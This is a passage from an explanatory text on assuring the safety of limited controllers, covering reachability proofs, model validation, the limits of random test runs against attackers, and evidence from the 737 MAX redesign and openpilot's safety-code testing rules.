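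The designer has to list the harms and show that no permitted sequence of actions leads to them, for example with the ellipsoid method of Giraldo and colleagues. The designer must then check the model behind the calculation against measurements on the real equipment and leave a margin for the model's errors. The designer also needs evidence that an uncompromised controller can still do its job within the limit, including after a disturbance.

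Ordinary test runs can support the calculation but not replace it. If 300 randomly chosen runs finish without an accident, we can be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate under the same conditions is below 1 per cent. That figure doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the conditions.

If safety depends on how people respond, the evidence has to include tests with people. For the redesigned 737 MAX, airline crews flew simulated failures, and Boeing measured how much force pilots could apply to the wheel that moves the stabilizer by hand. The FAA also required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

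The review looked beyond the fault that caused the crashes, and Boeing and the FAA found a very unlikely computer failure that could also move the stabilizer and would have required a timely response from the pilots. A test limited to false sensor readings would not have revealed this failure. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the erroneous stabilizer commands it could produce.

Any change to the limiter or the controlled system can invalidate the evidence for either claim. comma.ai requires anyone who changes openpilot's safety code to add tests for whatever the change introduces. A larger valve or a new way to reset a budget also calls for new tests, even if the limiter's code hasn't changed.
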